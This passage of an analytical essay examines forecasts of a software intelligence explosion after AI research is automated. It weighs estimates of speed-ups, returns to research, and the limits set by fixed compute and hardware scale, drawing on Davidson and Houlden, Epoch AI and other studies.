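For a superhuman AI researcher, the same method gives an estimate of 417, which Kokotajlo and Lifland say "feels too high", and they rely on the survey-based methods instead. To get 417, they multiply the coder's 5 by six further gains, some of which extend gains already on the coder's list, and apply another deduction for lack of diversity. The largest gains are for "research taste", the ability to tell which experiments are worth running.

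Multiplying many guesses compounds small errors. If each of the six further gains were 50% too high, correcting them would reduce the 417 to 37. The 417 also applies to a system more capable than ASARA, so it is at best an upper limit, and too high to narrow the range.

### The growth model and the slow laboratory

Davidson and Houlden's own calculation uses the median exponents from their equations, 0.5 for α (the weight of labour) and 0.6 for λ (the penalty for duplicated work). Both apply to ASARA's extra researchers, but only α applies to their extra speed:

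- 30 times as many researchers: 30^(0.5 × 0.6) = 30^0.3 ≈ 2.8
- 30 times the thinking speed: 30^0.5 ≈ 5.5
- both together: 2.8 × 5.5 ≈ 15

The result depends heavily on treating speed and numbers differently. The simulation has only one kind of labour and applies both exponents to it. Treating the whole 900-fold increase as extra copies in those equations would give a speed-up of 900^0.3, or about 7.7. The result is also sensitive to α, whose value of 0.5 is an assumption. The combined speed-up would be about 5 with α at 0.3 and about 45 with α at 0.7.

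This method at least makes its assumptions explicit, but Ho and Whitfill's objection to using the growth model for such sudden changes applies here too. If a fixed stock of chips firmly limits the speed of research, the true speed-up could be well below 15, whatever α is today.

In the thought experiment, an AI company has the same chips as a real one but far fewer researchers, who also think far more slowly. Most people would expect it to make much less progress. If cutting labour would slow research that much, adding a lot of labour should speed it up a lot, unless today's companies happen to be at the point where more labour stops helping.

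The two cases might differ, partly because AI companies have developed their methods around the staff and chips they have. A company that suddenly had a huge amount of compute per researcher would waste much of it at first, so its poor results would exaggerate how much labour matters in the long run. Companies can also choose how to divide their money between salaries and chips, and would presumably hire more people if extra labour were worth much more than extra compute. On the other hand, talented researchers are scarce, and higher salaries can't make them think 30 times as fast. The compute behind leading AI systems has also grown enormously since the early 2010s, and research has continued at very different ratios of labour to compute. The thought experiment gives good reason to doubt a speed-up close to 1, but it isn't precise enough to separate a speed-up of 5 from one of 50.

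### Why the range is lower than the estimates

Every number in the table is above 8 except the figure for the superhuman coder, which is less capable than ASARA. Even so, Davidson and Houlden draw the initial speed-up from a log-uniform distribution between 2 and 32, with a median of 8. The speed-up is therefore equally likely to fall between 2 and 4, 4 and 8, 8 and 16, or 16 and 32. The chance that it exceeds 5 is about two in three.

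Davidson and Houlden deliberately chose a low range because the estimates compare full automation with research by people alone, as if a company switched overnight. In practice, weaker AI systems would have been speeding up research for some time before ASARA arrived. They would already have found many of the easy improvements, leaving ASARA with harder problems than the estimates assume. Davidson and Houlden suggest that if ASARA could speed up software progress 30 times, earlier systems might already have sped it up 10 times.

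In the model's equations, each doubling of software slows the pace of progress by 16%, so this effect could bring a speed-up of 15 down to 8 if software were about 3.6 doublings further along than people would have taken it by themselves. At the recent rate of four doublings a year, that is about 11 months of extra progress, so a single year in which AI doubled the pace of software progress would be enough.

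A cruder correction is to divide the estimates by the speed-up that AI already provides shortly before full automation. If that speed-up were 2, the estimates of 10, 15 and 21 would become 5, 7.5 and 10.5, which is close to the median Davidson and Houlden chose. If it were 10, they would become 1, 1.5 and 2.1, although most of the acceleration would have happened before the simulation began.

The contribution of earlier systems has been disputed. In December 2025, the AI 2027 team replaced its forecasting model with one that put the full automation of coding about three to five years later. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) attributes much of the change to lower expectations of how much AI would speed up research before full automation. If earlier systems contributed little, most of the easy gains would remain for ASARA, and the case for such a low range would be weaker.

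Events in 2026 support Davidson and Houlden's caution. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, Anthropic reported in August that AI systems were completing 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the evaluation group METR has since estimated that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing roughly twice as fast as before.

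The five-year variant of the simulation includes these earlier systems. In it, the boost from AI starts at 10% and grows steadily to a value drawn from the same range of 2 to 32. Davidson and Houlden had already lowered that range to account for earlier systems, so the variant seems to subtract some of the easy gains twice.

### The speed-up if progress never accelerates

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has pointed out that automating AI research would speed up progress even if the software loop never became strong enough to accelerate by itself. Forethought later published a tool for estimating the size of this speed-up. Using his own quick guesses as inputs, Davidson estimates in *Speed-up calculator* that software progress would be 3.3 times as fast as today. If software accounts for half of all progress and compute keeps growing as before, overall progress would be 2.1 times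 as fast (0.5 + 0.5 × 3.3).

The calculator combines two effects. The first is that the research workforce, which today grows only as fast as companies can hire, grows with compute after automation, because more chips can run more AI researchers and also train better ones. The second is a feedback loop, which multiplies the pace of progress even when r is below 1. A 1% improvement in software adds 1% to research labour, which in the long run improves software by a further r%, which adds more labour, and so on. The total is 1 + r + r² + …, or 1/(1 − r). With r at 0.5, the loop doubles the pace of progress, and with r at 0.8 it makes progress five times as fast.

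Davidson's later result of 3.3 measures something different from the 2025 median of 8. The 8 is the speed-up just after a sudden 900-fold increase in research labour, with compute fixed, while the 3.3 is a speed-up that could continue for as long as compute keeps growing, provided that r is below 1. In that case, a one-off increase in labour makes progress faster for a while but doesn't affect the long-run rate. An initial speed-up of 8 could therefore be followed by a long-run speed-up of 3.3, so the later result is no reason to raise or lower the 2025 median.

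## Returns to research: does progress speed up or slow down?

Once AI has taken over the research, software progress keeps accelerating only if the returns to research (r) are above 1. Davidson and Houlden estimate r from past data by measuring how many times software doubled each time cumulative research effort doubled. They use cumulative effort because doubling a workforce overnight doesn't immediately double the level of a technology. By this measure, 200 people contribute twice as much in a year as 100 people.

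Suppose people have put 100 researcher-years into a piece of software, and 100 AI researchers then take over. Each time the software's efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers.

| AI researchers at work | Next doubling if r is 0.5 | Next doubling if r is 1 | Next doubling if r is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 researcher-years, 3 years | 100 researcher-years, 1 year | 41 researcher-years, 5 months |
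| 200 | 1,200 researcher-years, 6 years | 200 researcher-years, 1 year | 59 researcher-years, 3.5 months |
| 400 | 4,800 researcher-years, 12 years | 400 researcher-years, 1 year | 83 researcher-years, 2.5 months |

If r is 1, the work needed and the workforce both double with each doubling of software, so every doubling takes a year. Each doubling requires cumulative effort to rise 1.4-fold if r is 2 and fourfold if r is 0.5. The example leaves out duplicated effort, which would make the doubling times change more gradually but wouldn't move the threshold.

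Davidson and Houlden's median estimate of r is 1.2, not far above the threshold of 1. They draw r from a log-uniform distribution between 0.4 and 3.6, a factor of three either side of the median. Under this distribution, r has a 58% chance of starting above 1, so they put the chance of initial acceleration at about 60%.

### The evidence from past software

The estimate starts from an r of 1.4 for computer vision, with a 90% interval of 0.8 to 2.4. This figure comes from Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* (2024), which covers five fields. For vision, Epoch AI combined one average growth rate for training efficiency and a count of authors publishing in the field with fairly uninformative prior assumptions, which amounts to a Bayesian update on a single data point. According to Eth and Davidson, training efficiency in vision doubled about every nine months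 from 2012 to 2022, so an r of 1.4 implies that research effort doubled roughly once a year.

The same method gave central estimates of 1.1 for linear programming (a standard type of optimisation problem), 1.6 for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles known as satisfiability problems. None of the four estimates differs significantly from 1.

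Davidson and Houlden call the vision estimate the best-quality data on the question, but Epoch AI puts more weight on computer chess. The developers of Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, estimate how much each update improves its play and record how many tests they run. This provides a detailed history of effort and results instead of a single average. The chess estimate is 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, slightly below the threshold but not by enough to rule out a value above it. Eth and Davidson consider chess less relevant to frontier AI than image recognition.

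Epoch AI concluded that its findings were consistent with a self-accelerating software loop but were not strong evidence for one. Hardware and software have improved at similarly rapid rates, perhaps because better hardware let researchers explore more complex algorithms. If so, the estimates credit researchers with some progress that came from better hardware.

Returns vary widely between fields. Epoch AI estimates an r of about 0.25 for the US economy as a whole, and an earlier study by economists found 0.32. For computer hardware, Davidson has estimated about 7, though Eth and Davidson think this may be too high. Their rough estimate for algorithms in general is 4, based on the median type of algorithm improving by 28% a year on large problems while the numbers of US programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year. They advise treating this figure with great caution,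 and most programmers don't work on inventing better algorithms.

Eth and Davidson's best guess for r was 1 to 4, allowing for gains in capability as well as efficiency. They then lowered it to 0.5 to 2 because chips would stay fixed. Davidson and Houlden do the same kind of calculation in smaller steps.

### From 1.4 to 1.2

The vision data measure training efficiency, which Davidson and Houlden convert into extra copies, the unit used in the simulation. Small machine learning experiments suggest that using a doubling of training efficiency to train a more capable model is worth about 1.7 doublings in the number of copies. Studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. Davidson and Houlden give the experiments more weight and settle on 2, which raises r from 1.4 to 2.8.

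Davidson and Houlden then raise r by a factor of 1.45, to 4, to account for improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning, scaffolding and better prompts. OpenAI used techniques of this kind to build o1, its first reasoning model. These gains could be large, especially if they let AI systems think faster, but they might run out quickly unless the underlying model also improves. Davidson and Houlden don't derive the factor of 1.45 from data, but it is close to the adjustment they make for these improvements when estimating how fast software has recently doubled.

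The first cut, from 4 to 3, accounts for the limit that fixed compute puts on experiments. In the past, growing compute let researchers run more experiments of any given size each year, which produced some of the progress. With compute fixed, extra researchers would achieve less. Davidson and Houlden keep the cut small because they think the most valuable experiments are about as large as a leading model's training run. Those runs have grown along with the supply of chips, so researchers haven't been able to do more of them. Improvements made after training also depend less on large experiments.

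Forethought's equations would suggest a larger cut to r if compute for experiments had grown at least as fast as the number of researchers. At the median α of 0.5, at least half of the growth in research input would then have come from compute, and removing that share would cut r from 4 to 2 or less. The remaining steps would take r to about 0.8. The smaller cut therefore depends on Forethought's argument that the number of large experiments did not grow.

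Next, Davidson and Houlden reduce r from 3 to 1.7 because the scale of the hardware would also stay fixed. Larger machines let researchers look for algorithms that work only at the new scale, where nobody has yet found the easy improvements. To estimate how much this helped, Davidson and Houlden use OpenAI's measurements of the compute needed to train an image recognition system to a fixed level of performance. That compute fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, so efficiency doubled every 16 months, compared with every 9 months in Epoch AI's data. They therefore multiply r by 9/16.

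Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that this correction is imperfect. The hardware needed for a fixed level of performance shrinks as algorithms improve, so OpenAI's method doesn't hold hardware scale constant either. They think progress at a fixed hardware scale might be slightly faster. The two sets of measurements also cover different periods, so some of the gap between 9 and 16 months may have nothing to do with scale.

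The last step lowers r from 1.7 to 1.2 because returns will probably worsen before ASARA arrives. Returns diminish more steeply in most fields than in software, and software may become more like those fields. Davidson and Houlden assume that software is about ten orders of magnitude from its limits and that r falls steadily to zero over that distance, by 0.17 per order of magnitude. They expect about three orders of magnitude of progress by 2030, which lowers r by 0.5.

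The assumed distance doesn't quite match the rest of the paper. The paper's median distance to the limits is 11 orders of magnitude when ASARA arrives, and 14 in the five-year variant of the simulation, which starts three orders of magnitude earlier. Spreading the decline over 14 orders of magnitude would leave r at about 1.3 instead of 1.2. The date matters too, since r would have had less time to fall if ASARA arrived well before 2030.

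### Adjustments as large as the evidence

Together, the two upward adjustments multiply r by almost 3, and the three downward ones divide it by about 3.4. They nearly cancel, so the final estimate is close to the original measurement. But each combined factor is about as large as the spread of Epoch AI's interval, whose upper end is three times its lower end.

Removing one step at a time, while keeping the range at a factor of three on either side of the median, shows how much the result depends on each judgement.

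| Adjustment | Effect on r | Median r without it | Chance that r starts above 1 without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better capabilities | × 2 | 0.6 | 26% |
| Improvements after training | × 1.45 | 0.8 | 41% |
| No growth in compute for experiments | × 0.75 | 1.6 | 71% |
| Fixed scale of hardware | × 0.56 | 2.1 | 84% |
| Worsening returns before ASARA | × 0.7 | 1.7 | 74% |

With all five adjustments, the chance of acceleration is 58%. Reasonable people could disagree about any of them, and dropping a single one changes the chance to between about one in four and five in six, depending on which one. A wide range for r is therefore the right choice, and the 60% figure is best read as the authors' judgement that acceleration is somewhat more likely than not.

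### Counting only gains in efficiency

Converting capability gains into extra copies is the most speculative step, so Davidson and Houlden check what happens without it. They again start from 1.4 but count only improvements that reduce the compute needed to run AI systems.

Higher training efficiency lowers running costs, but not always by the same factor. Davidson and Houlden rely on research into the best balance between model size and amount of training data, which implies that a fourfold gain in training efficiency makes a model two to four times cheaper to run. This could halve r at most, and they lower their estimate of it to about 1. They then raise the estimate to between 1 and 2 because developers can cut running costs in other ways, such as training a small model to imitate a large one, sending easy tasks to smaller models, storing a model's numbers at lower precision or reusing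 earlier calculations. They conclude that r is fairly likely to exceed 1 even without gains in capability.

This check is weaker support than it seems because it leaves out the three downward adjustments for fixed compute, fixed hardware scale and worsening returns. These would presumably apply to efficiency research too, and including them would lower the range from 1–2 to 0.3–0.6. On Davidson and Houlden's own figures, then, acceleration after ASARA depends on AI researchers becoming more capable as well as more efficient to run.

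The number of AI researchers a company can run depends most directly on running efficiency, but GovAI points out that existing estimates of r for AI research use training efficiency. Nobody knows how similar the returns are for the two kinds of efficiency. A proper estimate would combine both, but researchers haven't agreed on how to weigh one against the other.

### Estimates for language models

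Vision was the best starting point available to Davidson and Houlden, although they noted that preliminary work by Epoch AI pointed to a somewhat higher r for language models. Ho and Whitfill later estimated r for language models, vision and reinforcement learning, using the same Bayesian method as the earlier work. They combined existing estimates of how fast software had improved in each field with counts of the field's papers in OpenAlex, a public database of research.

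Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, with language models the highest. GovAI gives a 90% interval of 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, so the lower end is just above the threshold. The intervals for the other two are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71.

These figures are for past research done while compute was growing, so they are comparable to Davidson and Houlden's 1.4, not their 1.2. Ho and Whitfill calculate that correcting for fixed compute could bring all of these figures below 1.

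GovAI uses the averages across the three fields to estimate how fast progress might accelerate after full automation. Each doubling of software would take 76% as long as the one before, and the pace would rise tenfold in about a year and a half if nothing else slowed it. The averages imply an r of about 1.4, but they also imply that doubling the number of researchers at once would multiply the pace by 2.6. Ho and Whitfill say such a strong response is unrealistic and the data are too limited to estimate it well. They hope the estimates of r are more reliable.

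The difference greatly affects speed. With r still at 1.4 but Davidson and Houlden's p of 0.3, each doubling would take 94% as long as the one before. The pace would rise tenfold only after about 40 doublings, instead of between eight and nine. An r above 1 is therefore a poor guide to how dramatic the acceleration would be.

Ho and Whitfill also criticize their own data. Paper counts are meant as a proxy for research effort, on the assumption that more productive researchers publish more. But it is hard to decide which papers to count, because fields borrow from one another. The transformer, for example, uses "residual connections", which were heavily inspired by computer vision research. Counting only language papers would miss that research, but counting all vision papers would include many that did not contribute to language models.

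Such omissions bias r only if the missing research grew at a different rate from the research counted. If it grew more slowly, total effort doubled fewer times than measured, and the true r is higher. Ho and Whitfill think this is possible for academic research, which has probably grown more slowly than research at AI companies. They also tried measuring effort by OpenAI's staff and compute, but this leaves out everything the company learned from outsiders. But ideas from outside the leading companies may matter less, because nobody knows whether they work at the scale of the largest models until someone tries.

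A headcount can also mismeasure the growth in research effort because, as Eth and Davidson note, the average quality of researchers may have changed as the field grew. If newcomers were less able on average, a headcount would overstate that growth and understate r.

The measures of software progress are no better. Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate for each field, so they had to assume steady progress. Progress may have sped up with reasoning models, and an average would hide that. Ho and Whitfill also treat all software from a given year as equally good, an assumption they call dubious.

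More detailed data exist, but mostly inside AI companies. GovAI says better estimates of r would require knowing how companies divide their research spending among people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. It recommends that governments consider requiring companies to report this kind of information.

### Smarter researchers or more of them

All of these estimates are based on data about human researchers, whose numbers grew while their abilities stayed within the human range. An intelligence explosion would produce researchers unlike any that have existed, so the commenter who objected to counting greater intelligence as extra copies also doubted that these data were a good guide.

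The commenter imagined a person who had memorised and understood the entire internet. That person would approach research differently from anyone before, and might find many easy discoveries where others had run out of them. The same could happen each time a new AI system became the world's most intelligent researcher. Past evidence of how quickly ideas get harder for people to find would then be a poor guide to how quickly they get harder for the AI to find.

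Davidson replied that the model only needs a comparison between an average researcher and a slightly better one, so it doesn't require that any number of average researchers could match a genius. Suppose that raising researchers' productivity by one standard deviation helps as much as tripling their number, and that either change makes progress 1.5 times as fast. Davidson assumes that each further improvement of the same size also multiplies the pace by 1.5. Between five and six such improvements make progress ten times as fast. In the model, this counts as having about 500 times as many researchers, even if adding that many real people could never have produced the same speedup.

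The method works if the first step is measured correctly and later steps are worth as much as the first. By the commenter's argument, later steps could be worth more, because the most capable researcher has no rivals who have already made the easy discoveries. Davidson found this interesting and guessed that it would raise the estimate. He suggested testing it among people by checking whether the returns to ability rise near the top of a field, for instance between the tenth-best researcher and the best.

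The size of the first step is also in doubt. Davidson's median values imply that training AI researchers with ten times the effective compute makes research four times as fast. He compared this with a figure built from the AI 2027 survey, in which staff at leading AI companies estimated how much faster research would go with better researchers, and Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of how much effective compute it takes to turn a weaker human-level expert into a stronger one.

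Davidson's first answer was even lower, at 1.5, because of a mistake that a reader noticed. He had used 2.5, the gain for a real company, instead of 6.25, the survey's figure for a company of median researchers.

The original figure of 1.5 implied that doubling the effective compute used in training would speed up research less than running twice as many copies, which Davidson himself thought seemed wrong. With the corrected figure of 2.2 times per tenfold increase, doubling effective training compute makes research 27% faster, slightly more than the 23% from doubling the copies.

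The large gap between 2.2 and 4 affects whether r is above 1. A gain of 4 times per tenfold increase corresponds to the factor of 2 that Davidson and Houlden use for better capabilities. A gain of 2.2 times corresponds to a factor of about 1.1, which would lower the final r from 1.2 to about 0.7. r equals 1 at a gain of about 3.2 times, or a factor of 1.7. The estimate from the machine learning experiments is almost exactly that, so using it alone would put r at 1.0, while using only the studies of human productivity would put r at about 1.5.

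Davidson accepted that he might have given too much weight to capability gains. But 2.2 may be too low, because Greenblatt's estimate doesn't put all of the extra compute into raising ability. The reader who found the error thought 4 would still fall within a reasonable 90% range.

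## Fixed compute, scale and data as brakes on the loop

Davidson and Houlden model research with a Cobb-Douglas function, in which extra labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If labour and compute have equal weights, a company that lost half its chips could do the same amount of research by doubling its labour. The elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another, is always 1 in a Cobb-Douglas function.

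If the true elasticity is below 1, fixed compute puts a hard limit on the pace of research, no matter how many AI researchers there are or how clever they become. Davidson thinks 1 is probably a bit too high.

### What a lower elasticity does to the pace

A more general formula, called constant elasticity of substitution, adds one parameter, ρ (rho):

pace = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The elasticity equals 1/(1 − ρ), so Cobb-Douglas is the limiting case where ρ approaches 0. In Forethought's research note of April 2025, Davidson applies the formula to AI research with equal weights and ρ at −0.2. If today's compute and labour both equal 1 and compute stays fixed, labour^−0.2 shrinks towards zero as labour grows without limit. The pace then approaches (½)^−5 = 32, so research can never go more than 32 times as fast as today.

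ASARA's 900-fold increase in labour falls well short of that ceiling. It raises output about 10-fold, because 900^−0.2 is about 0.26, the average of 1 and 0.26 is 0.63, and 0.63^−5 is about 10. With Cobb-Douglas, the same increase in labour would raise output by a factor of √900, or 30.

| ρ | Elasticity | Pace with 900 times the labour | Pace with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 2 |
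| −0.5 | 0.67 | 3.7 | 4 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.8 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 17 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 30 | No limit |

Davidson reports that economists' estimates of ρ, which come from other parts of the economy, range from about −1.2 to −0.15. He treats the formula's result as the pace of software progress. In the August equations, that result would only be the research input, and the penalty for duplicated work (an exponent of 0.6) would still apply, reducing the 10 to 4 and the ceiling of 32 to 8. Unlimited labour would then only just reach the speed-up that Davidson and Houlden take as their median for the first day of ASARA.

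### How soon the limit would matter

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that this kind of limit would end a software explosion almost at once. They think research needs both thought and data from experiments. Among the software fields they have studied, AI has had the fastest growth in compute for experiments and the fastest software progress, both at three to four times a year, and they doubt this is a coincidence. They also point out that programming libraries and, more recently, AI coding tools have already automated much research work without dramatically accelerating science.

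Erdil and Barnett know of no good estimate of the elasticity of substitution for AI research, so they use an estimate of 0.7 from US manufacturing, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. They write that the explosion would then fizzle out before efficiency had improved tenfold.

Davidson says he isn't sure where that last claim comes from, but it can follow from the formula. In a Cobb-Douglas function with equal weights, 1% more labour always adds 0.5% to research input. With a negative ρ, that contribution shrinks as labour becomes plentiful, and the returns to research (r) shrink in proportion. If r is 1.2 when the contribution is 0.5%, it reaches 1 when the contribution falls to 0.42%. This happens once labour has grown 2.3-fold if ρ is −0.4, or 5.4-fold if ρ is −0.2.

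Davidson concludes in Forethought's note that the limit would probably matter late. He thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, and that its exact value within this range makes little difference until labour is about 100,000 times the human contribution. The formula only partly supports this. With 1,000 times the labour, it gives a pace of 10 if ρ is −0.2 and 32 if ρ is 0, already a threefold gap. With 100,000 times the labour, the figures are 20 and 316.

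Fixed compute reduces acceleration before it limits the pace of research. With 900 times the labour and ρ at −0.2, an extra 1% of labour adds only 0.2% to research input. If the r of 1.2 describes the mix of labour and compute before ASARA arrives, r then falls to about 0.5. It stays above 1 through ASARA's arrival only if ρ is above about −0.05. A company could therefore see research jump to many times its old speed and then immediately start to slow down.

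In the median case, the paper's Cobb-Douglas assumption, an elasticity of 1, gives 4.4 years of progress in the first year. We can rerun that case with ρ below zero and everything else unchanged, including the initial speed-up of 8. With ρ at −0.1, software doubles about 16 times in the first year, which is 2 years of progress. With ρ at −0.2, an elasticity of 0.83, it doubles about 13 times, or 1.6 years. If labour and compute have equal weight just after ASARA arrives instead of today, progress at ρ = −0.2 rises only to about 2.2 years, half the Cobb-Douglas figure.

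### Why Davidson expects a high elasticity

Davidson gives several reasons to distrust the economists' figures. One is that most of the figures come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, while a software explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. Nobody has tested the formula over such a range. This objection is fair, but it also applies to Cobb-Douglas.

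Most estimates of how easily labour and capital replace each other also cover only the first year or so after a change. Estimates over longer periods tend to find that the two replace each other more easily, and Cobb-Douglas fits long-run economic growth well. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that this is because businesses need time to invent production methods that suit a new mix of inputs. Millions of fast-thinking AI researchers might do this in days or weeks. In the extreme, they could work through the arithmetic of a small neural network in their heads instead of running the experiment on chips, though Davidson doesn't think this would be practical.

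The factory data also cover only the effect of adding workers, but in an explosion the workers would become smarter and faster too. Davidson expects compute to limit those gains less than the gains from adding workers. His main argument seems to be that there are several routes to better AI, including scaffolding and extrapolation from small experiments, and a company needs only one that isn't short of compute.

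Davidson also thinks the implied ceilings are too low. He finds a top speed below 10 implausible and one below 30 "kinda implausible", because unlimited labour could design better experiments, stop bad ones early and optimise every part of the system. This is his weakest reason, since it depends on his own judgement and on conversations with AI researchers, and most of the researchers Forethought interviewed about a sudden abundance of labour named experiments as the main constraint. He accepts that a sceptic could argue for a low ceiling.

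Given all this, he estimated a 10 to 40% chance of gaining at least five orders of magnitude of effective training compute in under a year without new chips. Forethought equates five orders of magnitude with about five years of progress, slightly more than the median run of the August simulation produces in its first year.

### Whether experiments get cheaper

Davidson also argues that research needs experiments, and that compute matters only for running them. When better algorithms halve the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. Labour and experiments therefore both grow during an explosion, even though the number of chips is fixed.

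Davidson and Houlden count one doubling of training efficiency as two doublings of software. If the compute needed per experiment falls at that rate, r in the median case starts at about 1.4 instead of 0.5, even with ρ at −0.2.

Fixed compute might still slow the loop if the experiments worth running are close in size to the largest training runs, because better algorithms don't let a company run more of those. Davidson thinks that if this were right, software progress would already have slowed. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments anyone could run has fallen, yet software progress has kept its pace.

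Economists have used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to study how easily compute can replace researchers' labour. They measured how strongly each company shifted towards compute as it became cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A strong shift implies that compute can replace labour easily.

Labour and compute look like substitutes if the analysis counts all research compute alike. The estimated elasticity of substitution is then 2.6 without the 2024 data, 2.3 for DeepMind alone and 1.5 from 2020 onwards. If the analysis counts only how many near-frontier experiments the compute could support, the estimates for the same three samples fall to −0.1, 0.0 and −0.8, which suggests strong complements. An elasticity can't be negative in this model, so these results are best read as zero, meaning that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

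The two results differ because training runs grew so much over the period. Suppose a company gives each researcher 100 times as much compute while its largest training run also becomes 100 times larger. The company has shifted heavily towards chips if we count compute, but each researcher can run only as many near-frontier experiments as before, even though the price of compute has fallen.

The 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, are too few to show which count is right. The economists also had to estimate much of the information on wages and research compute. Even the finding of easy substitution is fragile, because another way of calculating the price of compute lowers that elasticity to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. That isn't clearly different from 1, but it corresponds to a ρ of −0.12, which would more than halve the first-year progress in the median run if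 the compute needed for each experiment didn't fall.

In a summary Davidson co-wrote, GovAI describes the evidence on compute as mixed. It accepts that if useful experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs, an explosion looks impossible on the limited data available. But it is unclear whether experiments must grow that much. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at the frontier, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales, and automated researchers might get better at it.

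### Estimating r from what companies spend

Ho and Whitfill approach the problem from another direction. Besides counting published papers, they estimated r from the inputs of an AI company, using OpenAI's staff and compute after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They assumed steady progress, in which case r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research input:

r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

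The rates are continuous, so a rate of 1.1 means software efficiency triples each year. Compute grows 3.7-fold a year (a rate of 1.3) and staff 2.3-fold (0.85). Compute's weight of 0.67 is its estimated share of research spending, which equals its contribution to research if markets are competitive.

This r is just under 1 when compute is still growing. With chips fixed, only labour can grow, and labour accounts for a third of research input. Ho and Whitfill therefore divide r by three, which leaves about 0.32. The same correction lowers their estimates based on counting papers from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6. Davidson and Houlden cut r by only a quarter at the corresponding step.

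The result depends on two uncertain numbers: the growth rate of software efficiency and the relative weight of labour and compute. If efficiency rises tenfold a year instead of threefold, the first estimate of r becomes 2.0 and the corrected one 0.67. For the corrected r to reach 1, efficiency would have to rise about thirtyfold a year. But if labour and compute have equal weight, as in Davidson and Houlden's median case, tenfold growth gives a corrected r of about 1.1. Ho and Whitfill guess that compute's share of spending is between 0.59 and 0.75, and anywhere in that range the corrected r stays below 1 even with tenfold growth.

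They also warn that dividing by three may be too lenient, because it assumes Cobb-Douglas, in which fixed compute is only a handicap. If both inputs are essential, research input eventually grows only as fast as compute, and r no longer determines whether an explosion happens.

A forum commenter who had worked on the AI Futures Model did a similar calculation for OpenAI, with software progress at ten times a year, and got an r between 1.8 and 2.8 before any correction for fixed compute. The commenter still declined to predict an explosion, because "cognitive labour" covers activities that depend on compute to very different degrees. Writing the code for experiments quickly hits a limit, because however much labour a company has, it eventually has to wait for its chips. Choosing which experiments to run might not hit that limit, because better choices get more out of each experiment.

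Most of the commenter's probability of a very fast takeoff depended on a "taste-only singularity", driven by better choices of experiments. There is very little data on how much research taste matters. The AI Futures Project surveyed AI researchers and got a central estimate that going from median to the best human taste would make algorithmic progress 3.7 times as fast. How quickly AI systems' taste would improve beyond that is even less certain, and the commenter called this the largest source of uncertainty in the team's forecast. If the argument is right, a single elasticity for all research labour is too crude, and better taste could sustain an explosion after extra coding labour stopped helping.

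*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats all of these limits as ways a feedback loop can weaken. In its account, acceleration sustains itself if a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the rate of further improvement by more than 1% while outside inputs stay fixed. A shortage of human labour, training data or compute (for training, for experiments or for running the AI researchers) can push the response below 1%. In the paper's rough calibration, a one-point rise on a general index of AI capabilities would have to raise research productivity by 15% to meet this condition, and the rise since the launch of coding agents has been about 9%. The 9% figure describes research that people still lead, so it doesn't test what would happen after full automation. Cunningham and colleagues also think the loop has been getting stronger.

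### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

A fixed supply of chips also limits the size of training runs. Some innovations are scale-dependent, meaning they help little in small training runs and more in large ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. Mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of a network for each piece of text, might make training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10^20 floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps used to measure training compute) and 4 times as efficient in a run of 10^25 FLOP.

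Suppose researchers invent this design while training runs are small, and someone measures its benefit after runs have grown to 10^25 FLOP. The researchers get credit for two doublings of efficiency, but they would have gained only a seventh of one doubling if compute had stayed fixed. An r calculated from the two doublings is far too high for a world where compute no longer grows.

The best evidence that this has happened on a large scale comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025). They tried to explain an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. They removed well-known innovations from small models and measured how much more compute the models then needed. Together, the changes they tested, including the switch to the transformer, made training 7.9 times more efficient,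 while multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7 times. Even with generous allowances for better data and other innovations they didn't test, the total gain stayed below 100 times.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained models of several sizes to see how the gains changed with scale. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, an older type of network for processing text, grew from 7.9 times to 29 times in their experiments. Extrapolating to 2023 compute levels, they estimate that switching from LSTMs to early transformers gives a 352-fold gain. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data gives a further 3.7-fold gain. These two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the 3,360-fold gain they can account for, measured on a logarithmic scale.

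The measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that, for a series of growing mixture-of-experts models, efficiency improves by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at a constant twofold advantage relative to an ordinary transformer. The 63% trend comes entirely from larger training runs, with no new algorithms invented along the way.

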